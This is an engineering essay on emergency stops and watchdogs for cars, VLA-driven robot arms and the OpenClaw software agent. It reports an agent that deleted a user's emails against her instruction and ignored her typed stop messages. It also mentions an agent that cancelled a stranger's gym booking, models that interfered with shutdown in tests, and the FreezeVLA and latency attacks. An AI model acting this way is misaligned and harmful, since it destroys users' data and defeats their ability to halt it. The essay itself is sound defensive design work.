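When two controllers can both brake a car, they need a rule for resolving conflicts, and the simplest is to apply the stronger braking command. If the main software commands 1 m/s² before a turn and the emergency brake commands 9 m/s², the car brakes at 9. If the main software hangs and sends nothing, the emergency brake still works.

However, either controller can now cause needless braking. If each does so once every 10,000 miles, a car that has both will brake needlessly about twice as often as a car with one. Hard braking can also cause accidents. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its software sometimes braked unnecessarily hard. The regulator NHTSA links Zoox's vehicles to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and three of these collisions caused injuries. Braking may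 also be the wrong response, for example when the main software is steering around an obstacle and the tyres need their grip for the turn.

Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed in December 2018. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed on a priority rule, so City Safety could stay on while Uber's software drove. The rule depends on the circumstances, which the NTSB doesn't specify.

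Such a rule can prevent some needless braking, but the emergency brake then depends on whatever assesses the circumstances. In Tempe, the main software had a valid plan to avoid the obstacle from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulations, City Safety started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. A rule giving the main software priority whenever it had a valid plan would have delayed the emergency brake by 0.2 seconds, or almost 4 metres of travel, because of a plan that was about to fail. The priority rule should therefore not rely on the main software's assessment that it has the situation under control.

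Volvo's system had its own sensors, but Uber's radars could still disturb them through the air, a problem that is harder to see on a wiring diagram. Because physical interference can create a common-cause failure between parts that share no wires, engineers have to test two channels while both are running.

Uber also changed its own software. It removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and let braking increase by 20 m/s² per second, as in the third row of the table above. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour.

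Uber replayed the crash data with software from September 2018, which correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version also contained other changes. The replay therefore can't show which change would have prevented the crash.

### The operator as the last fallback

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle the cases its software could not. She could take over at any time by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. But the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react, so she had to notice the danger herself.

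The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

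Even Volvo's earlier warning might not have given the operator enough time to stop the car. The board calculates that full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated warning. That limit seems cautious, since the estimate above suggests the car could just have stopped if full braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact. Even then, she would have had little more than a second after the warning to look up, understand the scene and brake fully.

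In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause, arguing that her loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips. The objection is persuasive for the design of a fallback, although watching a show goes beyond a lapse of attention and Uber's rules prohibited phone use. The NTSB itself cites research showing that people monitor automation very poorly and notice its failures less often when failures are rare. Uber also had reason to expect the problem. In the 11 months up to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely reviewed in-car videos.

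About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. After the crash, it restored the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera works like a watchdog for the operator, but its only corrective action is a sound. A safer design would slow and stop the car if the operator didn't respond.

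### Zoox's collision check

Zoox's robotaxis have no operator on board. Remote staff can suggest a route, but they don't drive, so any emergency braking has to be automatic. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a reprint of the company's own description, explains that a separate collision check evaluates each trajectory the main system plans. The check uses its own perception and algorithms and can intervene if the trajectory is unsafe. The Next Web (2026) calls this a veto.

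The check and the main system share at least one input, the planned trajectory, so the check also needs a rule for when no trajectory arrives. Both presumably use the same brakes. Zoox mentions redundant hardware for the vehicle as a whole, but it doesn't claim that the check has its own sensors, computer or power supply. If the two use the same sensors, a dirty lens could blind both.

Separate perception software would still have been valuable in Tempe, where the sensors detected Herzberg in time but the software misinterpreted the data. A simple check that tracked her position without classifying her could have found that she was moving toward the car's lane. It is unclear how well Zoox's check does this, because the company publishes no figures on how often it intervenes or misses a danger. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the safety case reflects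 Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

Zoox has another separate channel, but it acts only after a collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company reported that a stopped or very slow vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive on. If a collision had put the person there, a parallel system would detect the impact and notify remote staff, but it would not respond to a person who was there for any other reason.

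## Detecting a stalled vision-language-action model

A collision check like Zoox's has nothing to evaluate when the main system stops sending trajectories. On a robot that runs a vision-language-action model (VLA), such a stall can stay hidden for about a second, because the robot keeps carrying out movements left over from the last inference. The motors still receive valid commands on time during that second, so a watchdog that only checks for commands doesn't expire.

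### Synchronous and asynchronous inference

In synchronous inference, the robot carries out an action chunk, captures new images and waits while the model computes the next chunk. In asynchronous inference, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA from Xiaomi that can run in either mode.

In synchronous mode, the arm pauses while it waits for each new chunk of actions, so longer chunks mean fewer pauses. In *When to Switch* (2026), Yu, Kim and colleagues cut a real robot's idle time to about a fifth by making its chunks four times as long. But the robot then moves for longer without using new images, and errors in long chunks concentrate where the robot changes from one part of a task to the next, such as from approaching an object to grasping it.

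When the model hangs, an arm that follows position commands has already stopped and stays still in synchronous mode, but is still moving in asynchronous mode.

Asynchronous mode also makes it harder to join one chunk to the next. When a new chunk arrives, the time for its first few actions has already passed, and the rest may not fit what the arm is doing. For example, the old chunk might take the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) proposes real-time chunking, which fixes the actions that the robot will carry out while the model computes the new chunk and generates the others to follow on smoothly.

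In tests on six real-world tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, real-time chunking worked as well with 200 milliseconds of added delay as without. Two other methods, which average overlapping chunks, made the arms oscillate so strongly under the added delay that the robot's protective stop triggered. Real-time chunking is clearly better for the work, but it removes a warning sign, because someone watching the arm could hardly tell from its motion that the delay had nearly tripled.

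### Measured delays

A robot that receives 50 commands a second has a control period of 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 76 milliseconds that Physical Intelligence's VLA π0 needs to generate a chunk of actions on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Black and colleagues measured the same time for its successor, π0.5, counting only computation on the card. Xiaomi's model takes 80 milliseconds on the same card. On the cheaper RTX 4060, π0.5 takes 303 milliseconds, according to *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

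*Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027), accepted for a conference next April, measured the round trip from sending the images to receiving the chunk. It took the slowest round-trip time in each run and averaged these across runs. Jetson Thor and Jetson AGX Orin are computers small enough to fit on a robot.

| Model | RTX 4090 | Jetson Thor | Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 143 ms | 127 ms | 207 ms |
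| π0.5 | 136 ms | 181 ms | 457 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 149 ms | 307 ms | 528 ms |
| Cosmos-Policy | 443 ms | 1,023 ms | 2,558 ms |

Cosmos-Policy is slow because it generates future video frames together with the actions. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel almost 1.3 metres while Cosmos-Policy ran one inference on the Orin.

A model that runs in a data centre also has a network delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists an estimate of 273 milliseconds for π0 over a 4G connection to a slow cloud server. It also lists an estimate of 31 milliseconds for an RTX 4090, less than half the figure Wang and colleagues report, so designers should measure the delay on their own robot.

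### Why the stall stays hidden

The execution buffer stores actions that the model has output but the robot has not yet carried out. In every control period, a small program called the chunk executor takes the next action from the buffer and sends it to the motor controller.

In pseudocode published by Black and colleagues, one function supplies an action every 20 milliseconds while a background loop runs the model and replaces the current chunk of actions when a new one is ready. A lock prevents the function and the loop from using the shared data at the same time. The loop releases the lock during inference so that the function can keep supplying actions. If the model hangs during inference, the function continues through the old chunk. The pseudocode doesn't specify what happens after the last action.

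The loop also forecasts the next delay as the longest of the last ten. This forecast can't reveal a hang, because the loop records a delay only after the new chunk arrives.

While the model hangs, the motor controller still receives a buffered command every 20 milliseconds, so its watchdog doesn't expire until the buffer is empty. The model's computer may also keep sending a heartbeat from another part of the program. A task check-in like the one the Camry lacked would detect the hang if the model's task set its flag only after finishing a chunk, but it wouldn't detect a fault in the camera or the network.

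### Checking observation age

A deadline watchdog on the chunks would detect a hung model, but several other faults can leave the robot acting on old images while chunks keep arriving:

| Fault | Check for new commands | Check for new chunks | Check of observation age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model hangs | Expires only when the buffer is empty | Expires | Expires |
| Images wait in a queue | Doesn't expire | Doesn't expire | Expires |
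| The camera freezes | Doesn't expire | Doesn't expire | Expires |
| The camera freezes, but its driver marks each repeated image as new | Doesn't expire | Doesn't expire | Doesn't expire |
| The chunk executor hangs | Expires | May not expire | Doesn't expire if the executor runs the check |

A queue forms when the camera sends images faster than the model processes them. If four images are waiting and the model processes two a second, a new image waits two seconds before the model starts on it, but the model still outputs an action chunk every half second.

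A frozen camera can be hard to notice. Xiaomi's software combines the measurements that each sensor took closest to a given moment. If one camera stops, the software keeps using its last image, so the model still receives a complete input unless the software also limits how far apart in time the measurements may be.

To check the observation age, which Jung and colleagues call observation staleness, the software has to keep the capture time with the image, the chunk and every action in the buffer. If a chunk depends on several cameras, the oldest image determines its observation age. If the model runs on a server with a different clock, the robot's computer can number each request and store the capture time with that number, which the server returns with the chunk.

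In some designs, a watchdog needs one limit on the age of the latest image and another on the age of the plan or action chunk. Black and colleagues describe VLAs with a large, slow model that plans and a small, fast one that generates the actions. If the large model hangs, the small one may keep producing new actions for an outdated plan. Agouzoul tested a method in which a small network corrects every action using the latest image while the underlying chunk gets older.

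In asynchronous mode, the observation age rises steadily until a new chunk replaces the old one. If the robot starts an inference every n actions, the control period is T and the delay is D, then:

greatest normal age = n × T + D

The age limit has to be above this value, or it would stop a healthy robot. It also has to be below the duration of the whole chunk, or the buffer would run out first.

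The same sum determines how quickly a working robot reacts. Lu and colleagues show that when an event occurs at a random moment, the robot's reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between D and n × T + D.

### A worked example

Suppose that the packing arm uses the settings from Black and colleagues' robots, with chunks of 50 actions, 50 actions a second and a new inference every 25 actions. With a delay of 76 milliseconds, the greatest normal age is 25 × 0.02 + 0.076 = 0.576 seconds. The designer sets the limit at 0.65 seconds. The model then hangs on an image:

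| Time since the last usable image | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera captures the image |
| 0.076 s | The chunk arrives, with 46 actions that are still usable |
| 0.5 s | The camera captures the next image, and the model hangs on it |
| 0.576 s | The next chunk fails to arrive, and the arm continues with the 21 actions it has left |
| 0.65 s | The observation age reaches the limit, and the watchdog requests a stop |
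| 0.67 s | The arm starts to brake |
| 0.92 s | The arm stands still |
| 1 s | Without the watchdog, the buffer would now be empty |

The arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 20 milliseconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². After the last usable image it travels:

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.40 m

Without the watchdog, it could travel half a metre before the buffer ran out, or farther if the actions are speeds rather than positions.

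With an emergency stop button wired to the drives, a person can stop the arm without waiting for the age limit. After the press, the arm travels only its reaction and braking distances, about 0.07 metres together. If the person takes half a second to react, the arm travels another 0.25 metres. The person also has to notice the fault first, which is difficult while the arm is still moving smoothly.

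The watchdog's margin of 74 milliseconds accounts for less than 0.04 metres of the 0.40 metres. Most of the distance comes from the interval between images. Even when the model is working normally, the arm can travel 0.29 metres after one image before it carries out an action based on the next, so no age limit can protect a hand 0.25 metres away, as in the first example. Protecting the hand requires a light curtain or another sensor with its own route to the drives.

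Running the model more often shortens the stopping distance considerably. If it runs every 10 actions, the greatest normal age falls to 0.276 seconds. A limit of 0.35 seconds then keeps the same margin, and the arm stops within 0.25 metres. However, Black and colleagues warn that changing chunks often makes the arm more likely to jerk between different ways of doing the task. The 76-millisecond delay also means that the robot has to carry out at least four actions between inferences.

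### Timers in layers

The chunk executor is the best place for the age check, because it has both the capture time and the execution time. But it is also software that can hang. A robot therefore needs timers at several points, each with a suitable fallback. These timeouts are illustrative and fit the worked example:

| Layer | What the timer checks | Timeout | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A new image has arrived | 100 ms | Hold |
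| Model server | The inference has finished | 130 ms | Report the fault and restart the model |
| Network | The server has replied to a request | 150 ms | Hold |
| Chunk executor | The observation age of the next action | 650 ms | Hold |
| Motor controller | A new command has arrived | 60 ms | Controlled braking, then power off |
| Safety relay | Time since a stop request | 300 ms | Power off |

In a hold, the arm brakes and stays in position with its motors on, as in stop category 2. A hold suits faults in the camera, model or network, because the executor and motor controller still work and the arm can keep its grip on a carton. Restarting a large model takes far longer than 0.65 seconds, so the arm has to hold until the model is running again. A late chunk that arrives during the hold may still pass the age check, because its image can be only a few hundred milliseconds old. The executor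 should discard it anyway, as after a Simplex takeover, and wait for a chunk based on an image taken after the arm stopped.

If commands stop arriving, the executor has probably failed. The motor controller then has to brake the arm without the executor and then turn off the power, as in stop category 1. The buffer prevents the motor controller from detecting a hung model, but it also separates the controller from the model's varying delay, so a timeout of only three control periods is enough to detect a hung executor. If the executor hangs just before a new chunk takes over, the observation age is at most 0.576 + 0.06 = 0.636 seconds when the motor controller intervenes, which is below the limit of 0.65. If the model has already stalled and the executor then hangs just before the age limit expires, the arm travels about 0.43 metres instead of 0.40.

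The safety relay activates safe torque off 300 milliseconds after a stop request, whatever the motor controller has done by then. The delay is just long enough for the arm to react and brake. A hung motor controller can't request a stop, so it needs a hardware watchdog that starts the relay's timer. The emergency stop button also starts the timer.

#### The ActFovea runtime

*ActFovea* (2026) describes a runtime, a layer of software between a VLA and a robot, with several of these responses. The runtime checks whether the camera images are consistent with the robot's movements. Depending on the result, it carries out all or only part of the chunk, slows the movement, or holds. A second stage verifies the actions, and either stage can stop the motion completely.

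The runtime starts a hold immediately if it finds strong evidence that the images are a replay of old ones. Otherwise, it starts the hold after a set number of stale inputs in a row. During the hold, it repeats the last gripper command, so a closed gripper stays closed. It releases the hold after enough fresh input. Because it checks the images themselves, it could detect a frozen camera even if the driver marks every repeated image as new.

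Counting stale inputs can be slow, though. If the packing arm checked one input every 25 actions, counting three stale inputs would take 1.5 seconds, which is longer than a chunk lasts. A limit in milliseconds is also easier to convert into a distance.

*ActFovea* also allows a small reverse movement before the hold. This could back the gripper away from a hand, but the arm would be moving when its images are unreliable, so it might hit something behind it. The hold consists of commands that the robot still has to carry out, so it belongs in the executor's layer, and the drives still need an independent stop.

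Jung and colleagues propose an interface that would make such checks easier to build. The software would report how many actions remain in the buffer, when they will run out, when the camera captured the latest image and the maximum age allowed for that image. They have not built a scheduler that uses this information, but an age watchdog would need much the same data.

### Setting the limit

If the limit is too tight, ordinary variation in the delay stops the arm. Each extra 100 milliseconds in the limit lets an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travel another 5 centimetres after a real stall. The 76 milliseconds in the example covers only the computation on the graphics card, so a limit based on that figure is probably too tight for a real robot.

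Black and colleagues measured the complete delay for real-time chunking on a mobile robot over 50 inferences:

| Part of the delay | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 97 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Network | 21 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Resizing the images | 11 ms | 5.0 ms |
| Other | 10 ms | 3.2 ms |
| Total | 139 ms | 6.7 ms |

The model is by far the slowest part, but its delay hardly varies. Most of the variation comes from the network and from the robot's small computer, which resizes the images. On a fixed robot with a faster computer, resizing took 1.4 milliseconds and the standard deviation of the total delay was only 2.3 milliseconds. A better computer or network connection may therefore reduce false trips more than a faster model would.

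With a delay of 139 milliseconds, the greatest normal age is 0.639 seconds, and a limit of 0.65 leaves a margin of only 11 milliseconds. If the delays followed a normal distribution, a bell curve around the average, a robot with two inferences a second would have this many false trips:

| Limit | Margin | One false trip about every | Distance after the last usable image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 s | 11 ms | 10 seconds | 398 mm |
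| 0.66 s | 21 ms | 10 minutes | 403 mm |
| 0.67 s | 31 ms | 3 days of operation | 408 mm |

An extra centimetre of travel makes an unusable arm practical if inference delays follow a bell curve around 139 milliseconds, but real delays rarely do. A busy network or another program may occasionally hold up an inference for several hundred milliseconds, which such a curve would practically rule out. The designer therefore has to set the limit from measured delays.

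The delay should be measured from the capture of the image until the new chunk is in the buffer. Wang and colleagues leave the time needed to obtain the image out of their definition of delay, as many papers do. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the newest image can already be 33 milliseconds old when inference starts. The robot should run its normal software during the measurement, with the network load and processor temperature at their usual working levels.

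The designer then decides how many false trips are acceptable. At two inferences a second, an eight-hour shift contains 57,600 inferences. If one false trip per shift is acceptable, at most one inference in 57,600 may exceed the limit. Fifty measurements are enough to estimate the typical delay but not to confirm a rate this low. If the designer records 172,800 inferences, or 24 hours of operation, and none exceeds the limit, she can be about 95% confident that the rate is low enough, provided that later days are similar. She should separately examine any inferences that never finished, since those are the failures the limit is meant to catch.

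Jung and colleagues use a simpler rule in their simulated tests, setting the limit at 1.5 times the average slowest round trip to leave headroom. This gives 204 milliseconds for π0.5 on an RTX 4090 and would give about 0.70 seconds for the packing arm. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but individual runs can exceed an average of maximums, and the tests didn't cover network jitter.

On a Jetson AGX Orin, the same rule gives a limit of 1.19 seconds. The 50-action chunk lasts only one second, so the buffer would run out before that limit. The designer would need a faster computer, a longer chunk or a lower action rate.

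After setting the limit, the designer has to recalculate the stopping distance. If the distance is too long, the designer should slow the arm or run the model more often. Lowering the limit into the normal range of delays would only cause false trips.

#### Slowing down before stopping

Suppose the network delays an inference by 300 milliseconds about once an hour, which raises the observation age to 0.94 seconds. A limit of 0.67 seconds would stop the arm at each delay, but a limit of 0.94 seconds would let it travel 0.54 metres after a real stall.

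The executor could instead slow the arm to half speed at 0.67 seconds and hold it only at 0.94 seconds. The arm would then travel about 0.44 metres after a real stall. After a short interruption, it would return to full speed without having stopped. Slowing down also makes the buffer last longer, because the robot uses its remaining actions at half the rate.

The watchdog shouldn't adjust its own limit to recent delays, although a forecast based on the last ten inferences is useful for joining chunks smoothly. If the limit rose with the delay, a gradual fault could raise it until it no longer protected anyone, and an attacker could do the same deliberately. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs that make a neural network do far more computation than usual, sometimes without changing its answer. Whether this causes an accident depends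 on the rest of the system, including its spare time, timeouts and fallback. With a fixed age limit, such an attack can stop the packing arm but can't keep it moving on old images.

A delay limit that keeps a robot safe may still be too loose for it to perform well. In Agouzoul's simulated tests, a small VLA with no correction for delay completed about 61% of its tasks without delay but only 10% to 12% when its images were 20 control steps old. Other methods performed much better at the same delay. A designer can therefore use a lower threshold to warn of poor performance and reserve the hold for the safety limit.

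### A frozen model that answers on time

Gu and colleagues distinguish between attacks that stop a robot from acting and attacks that slow its model down. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack of the first kind, in which manipulated images make a VLA stop moving the robot and ignore later instructions. The attack succeeded in 76.2% of cases on average across three models and four benchmarks.

A watchdog timer does not detect a model whose action chunks contain no useful movement, because the camera still supplies new images, the model still returns a chunk every half second, and the observation age stays within its normal range. If the arm has pinned someone's sleeve against a carton, the instruction "let go" has no effect, yet every watchdog reports a healthy system.

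An emergency stop button still works when the model stalls because its signal doesn't pass through the model. Pressing it keeps the arm from suddenly moving again while a colleague helps, but it doesn't open the gripper or move the arm away, so the machine also needs a manual release for its gripper or brakes. To detect the stall automatically, a monitor would have to check the content of the actions as well as their timing.

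## The OpenClaw inbox incident and stop messages to a language agent

An attacker can freeze a vision-language-action model with manipulated images, and the model then ignores instructions such as "let go". A typed "stop" can also fail to halt a software agent that is still taking actions. In this kind of agent, a language model chooses actions, like running a command or sending an email, and conventional software carries them out. OpenClaw, an open-source example, runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

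### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had handled a test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 Yue gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails without asking.

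The programmer Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The screenshot shows the agent running one command after another, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

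It is unclear how much she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds. Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days, so she could probably restore many of them.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation and the emails it has read approach that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says this made the agent lose her instruction to wait. Her explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the screenshot, which shows the agent's commands and not the text the model was working from.

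Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later apologised and saved her instruction as a permanent rule in a memory file. A rule in that file survives compaction, but it only works if the model follows it. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions whatever the model did, and so would software that blocks each action until the user approves it. Willison found that kind of block in the remote-control mode of Anthropic's Claude Code.

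Compaction could explain why the deletions began but not why they continued, since Yue's stop messages were new. Those messages failed at least partly because of how OpenClaw recognised stop requests.

### From the phone to the next command

A message from the phone first reaches the gateway, the OpenClaw process that receives messages and runs the agent. The gateway compares the message with a list of stop phrases and cancels the agent's current run if the message matches one. Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text, and the agent stops only if the model processes it and responds by stopping.

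| Point on the path | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Phone and messaging app | The phone has no signal, or the app has lost its connection to the gateway |
| Gateway | The process has hung, or the sender isn't authorised to give commands |
| Phrase check | The wording isn't on the list, so the message continues as ordinary text |
| Queue | The message waits behind current work, or a full queue discards it |
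| Context | Compaction shortens the message or removes what it referred to |
| Model | The model takes "that" to mean one command and tries a different one |
| Next tool call | Commands that have already started keep running |

By default, the queue holds up to 20 messages per conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. When it is full, the gateway normally removes the oldest messages and gives the model a summary of them. A user can instead configure the gateway to reject new messages, and an urgent message sent while 20 others were waiting would then never reach the model.

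In February, OpenClaw probably held ordinary messages by default until the current run ended. If Yue used the default setting, the model may not have read any of her messages before she killed the processes. The screenshot therefore shows that the agent kept working after she told it to stop, but not that the model understood her and refused.

### The change in release 2026.2.24

Before the incident, OpenClaw's list of stop phrases contained six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The old code, shown in *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required the whole message to match one of these words. Yue's three messages didn't match, although "stop" on its own would have.

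The fix added 14 stop phrases and made the check ignore punctuation at the end of a message. In release 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) also added "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. The new list covers all three of Yue's messages word for word, so her case almost certainly prompted the change.

| Message | Before | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| stop | Stops the run | Stops the run |
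| Stop! | Goes to the model | Stops the run |
| Do not do that | Goes to the model | Stops the run |
| Stop don't do anything | Goes to the model | Stops the run |
| STOP OPENCLAW | Goes to the model | Stops the run |
| Stop deleting my emails | Goes to the model | Goes to the model |

OpenClaw kept exact matching for a good reason. If any message containing "stop" ended the run, "don't stop until you've checked every folder" would end it too. But exact matching requires a frightened person to remember the right words, when they might naturally write "stop deleting my emails". A needless stop usually wastes a minute or two, while a missed one may let the agent delete hundreds of emails. For an agent that can delete things, treating any short message that begins with "stop" as a stop command would probably be better, even if it causes some needless stops.

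Other agents also use fixed words. GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes a list of these words that users can edit, with "STOP" as the default. In Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*, commands start with an exclamation mark, so people are unlikely to type one by accident. People are also unlikely to type OpenClaw's "/stop" command by accident.

A recognised stop phrase bypasses the message queue, and it doesn't depend on the model's context or how the model interprets it. The phone, messaging service and gateway must still work, and the sender must be authorised, because the gateway drops commands from senders who aren't on its list, according to All Things How.

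The gateway also needs its main thread to be free before it can act on a stop phrase. In May, OpenClaw (2026) changed how the software handles bursts of model output so that its timers for cancelling a run could fire during those bursts. If the main thread hangs completely, a watchdog on a separate thread kills the process after five minutes without progress, according to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*. The watchdog doesn't detect a gateway that is still running but deleting the wrong emails.

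### Stopping OpenClaw today

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives the current list of words that stop a run. The list includes "halt" but no longer includes "wait", which people often write without wanting to cancel anything. Anyone who learned the old list may type a word that no longer stops the run.

Ordinary messages now go into the current run by default, but only at certain points. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that a command already in progress finishes first. The gateway can skip the remaining commands if the model requested them in sequence, but commands requested in parallel all run before the model reads the message. The page warns that a request to stop in ordinary language doesn't confirm that anything has stopped, whereas a stop command reports what happened.

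As an invented example, suppose the agent runs a single command that trashes 1,200 emails at two per second. After 10 seconds, the user writes "please stop deleting things". The model doesn't read this until the command has finished and trashed the remaining 1,180 emails. If the user instead writes "stop" and the gateway ends the command within 2 seconds, the command trashes at most four more.

Even the right stop phrase may not end a command that the agent has started in the background. According to the documentation, users should end such a process by asking the agent to kill it, so the stop again depends on the model. Cancelling the task directly is better, and OpenClaw's *Release and CI* describes a page in the web interface where authorised users can do this.

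A safer design for bulk deletion would require repeated permission, like the wireless stop buttons that let a robot move only while it receives their signal. The software could let the agent trash 20 emails, then block further deletions until the user approves the next 20. If the phone lost its connection, the deletions would stop, and a mistake would affect at most 20 emails.

### Stops that bypass the agent

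When messages fail to stop the agent, a person can kill its process, disconnect it from the network, revoke its credentials or cut its power, all without the model's cooperation.

| Stop | What it bypasses | Actions already sent | Half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | Messaging app, queue and model | The mail server completes them | Stays half-finished, but the agent may resume after a restart |
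| Cutting network access at the router | The above and the computer's operating system | The server completes them, but its reply may not arrive | Online work stops, but local work may continue |
| Revoking credentials | The above and the computer's network | The server completes what it has already accepted | Work in that account stops, but work in other accounts continues |
| Removing power | All software on that computer | The server completes them | Files may be damaged, and the agent may resume when power returns |

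None of these stops reverses an action that another computer has already carried out. Willison records that in August 2026 an OpenClaw agent trying to get its user into a gym class found that it could cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. Stopping the agent afterwards wouldn't have restored that person's place.

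#### Ending the process

Yue killed the processes by hand. Doing the same today might only interrupt the work, because on many installations the operating system restarts a gateway that ends unexpectedly. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* explains that the new gateway then tells the agent to check the state of its unfinished work and continue. The agent gets its old conversation back, including any summary that left out an instruction, so deletions that someone killed the gateway to stop could resume.

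Restarting automatically is useful after a crash but dangerous after a deliberate stop. ISO's standard for emergency stops forbids it on machines. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* treats a run as final if the user explicitly cancelled it, so it is worth sending a stop phrase before ending the process, if there is time.

On a Mac, OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service* gives a stop command with the option "--disable", which keeps the gateway off until someone starts it again. The documentation is inconsistent about whether interrupted work then resumes. That page says an ordinary stop schedules no recovery, while the newer recovery page says interrupted work resumes at the next start. Until this is clear, the user should remove the agent's access to the inbox before starting the gateway again.

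A normal stop may also take time. OpenClaw's *Restart and supervision* describes letting current work continue for up to 5 seconds on a Mac and 315 seconds on Linux. In 315 seconds, the example agent could trash another 630 emails. The newer recovery page instead describes cancelling the work promptly. Killing the process is faster, but commands it started may keep running as separate processes, so the user has to check for those.

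#### Network, credentials and power

Cutting the network is the quickest stop if the user can't tell which process is responsible. It is better to cut it at the router than on the agent's computer, because an agent that can run commands may be able to change that computer's network settings. In tests, language models have interfered with a software shutdown, so at least one stop should be out of the agent's reach.

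If the model runs in a data centre, the agent can't choose new actions without a connection, but a script it has already started can still delete local files. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) also describes support for models that run on the user's own computer. When the connection returns, the agent may retry whatever failed. It may also lack confirmation of requests that succeeded, because the mail server could have moved an email to the trash before the server's reply was lost.

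Revoking credentials works even if the agent runs in a data centre or has started a copy of itself elsewhere, because the mail provider rejects their requests. The user can do this from a phone, but has to do it separately for every account the agent can use. Some services keep accepting an access token until it expires, often for up to an hour, so users should test in advance how quickly revocation takes effect.

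Pulling the plug is the last resort for stopping the computer itself. It corresponds to a category 0 stop and can likewise leave the system in a bad state, such as with a half-written database. Unlike revoking credentials, it does not affect jobs that the agent has already started on other servers. A laptop will also keep running on its battery.

Yue might have stopped the agent faster by revoking its Gmail access from her phone than by running to the Mac mini, if she had known where to find the setting. Anyone who lets an agent delete or send things should practise revoking its access beforehand, just as factories test their emergency stop buttons by pressing them.

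### Spoken stops for robots

A spoken "stop" goes through more steps than a typed one, because a microphone has to pick up the word and software has to recognise it before it can be interpreted. People increasingly control software agents by voice. In May 2026, OpenClaw let people on a voice call ask it to cancel a running task (OpenClaw, 2026).

For a robot, the delay alone can make speech unsuitable as an emergency stop. Suppose a worker takes 0.3 seconds to say "stop". The software waits another 0.5 seconds to check that the worker has finished speaking, transcribes the word in 0.2 seconds and passes it to a language model that takes 1 second to respond. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1 metre before it starts to brake. A small detector that recognises only the word "stop" might react 0.1 seconds after the worker has said it, which would cut the distance to 0.2 metres.

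Like OpenClaw's phrase list, such a detector doesn't rely on the language model's interpretation, but it still has to detect the word. Machine noise may drown it out, the worker may have a strong accent or be too far away, and an injured or choking person may be unable to speak. The worker may also shout "no!" or scream instead of saying the stop word. A microphone failure can go unnoticed because the signal resembles that of a quiet room, whereas a broken wire in an emergency stop circuit stops the arm.

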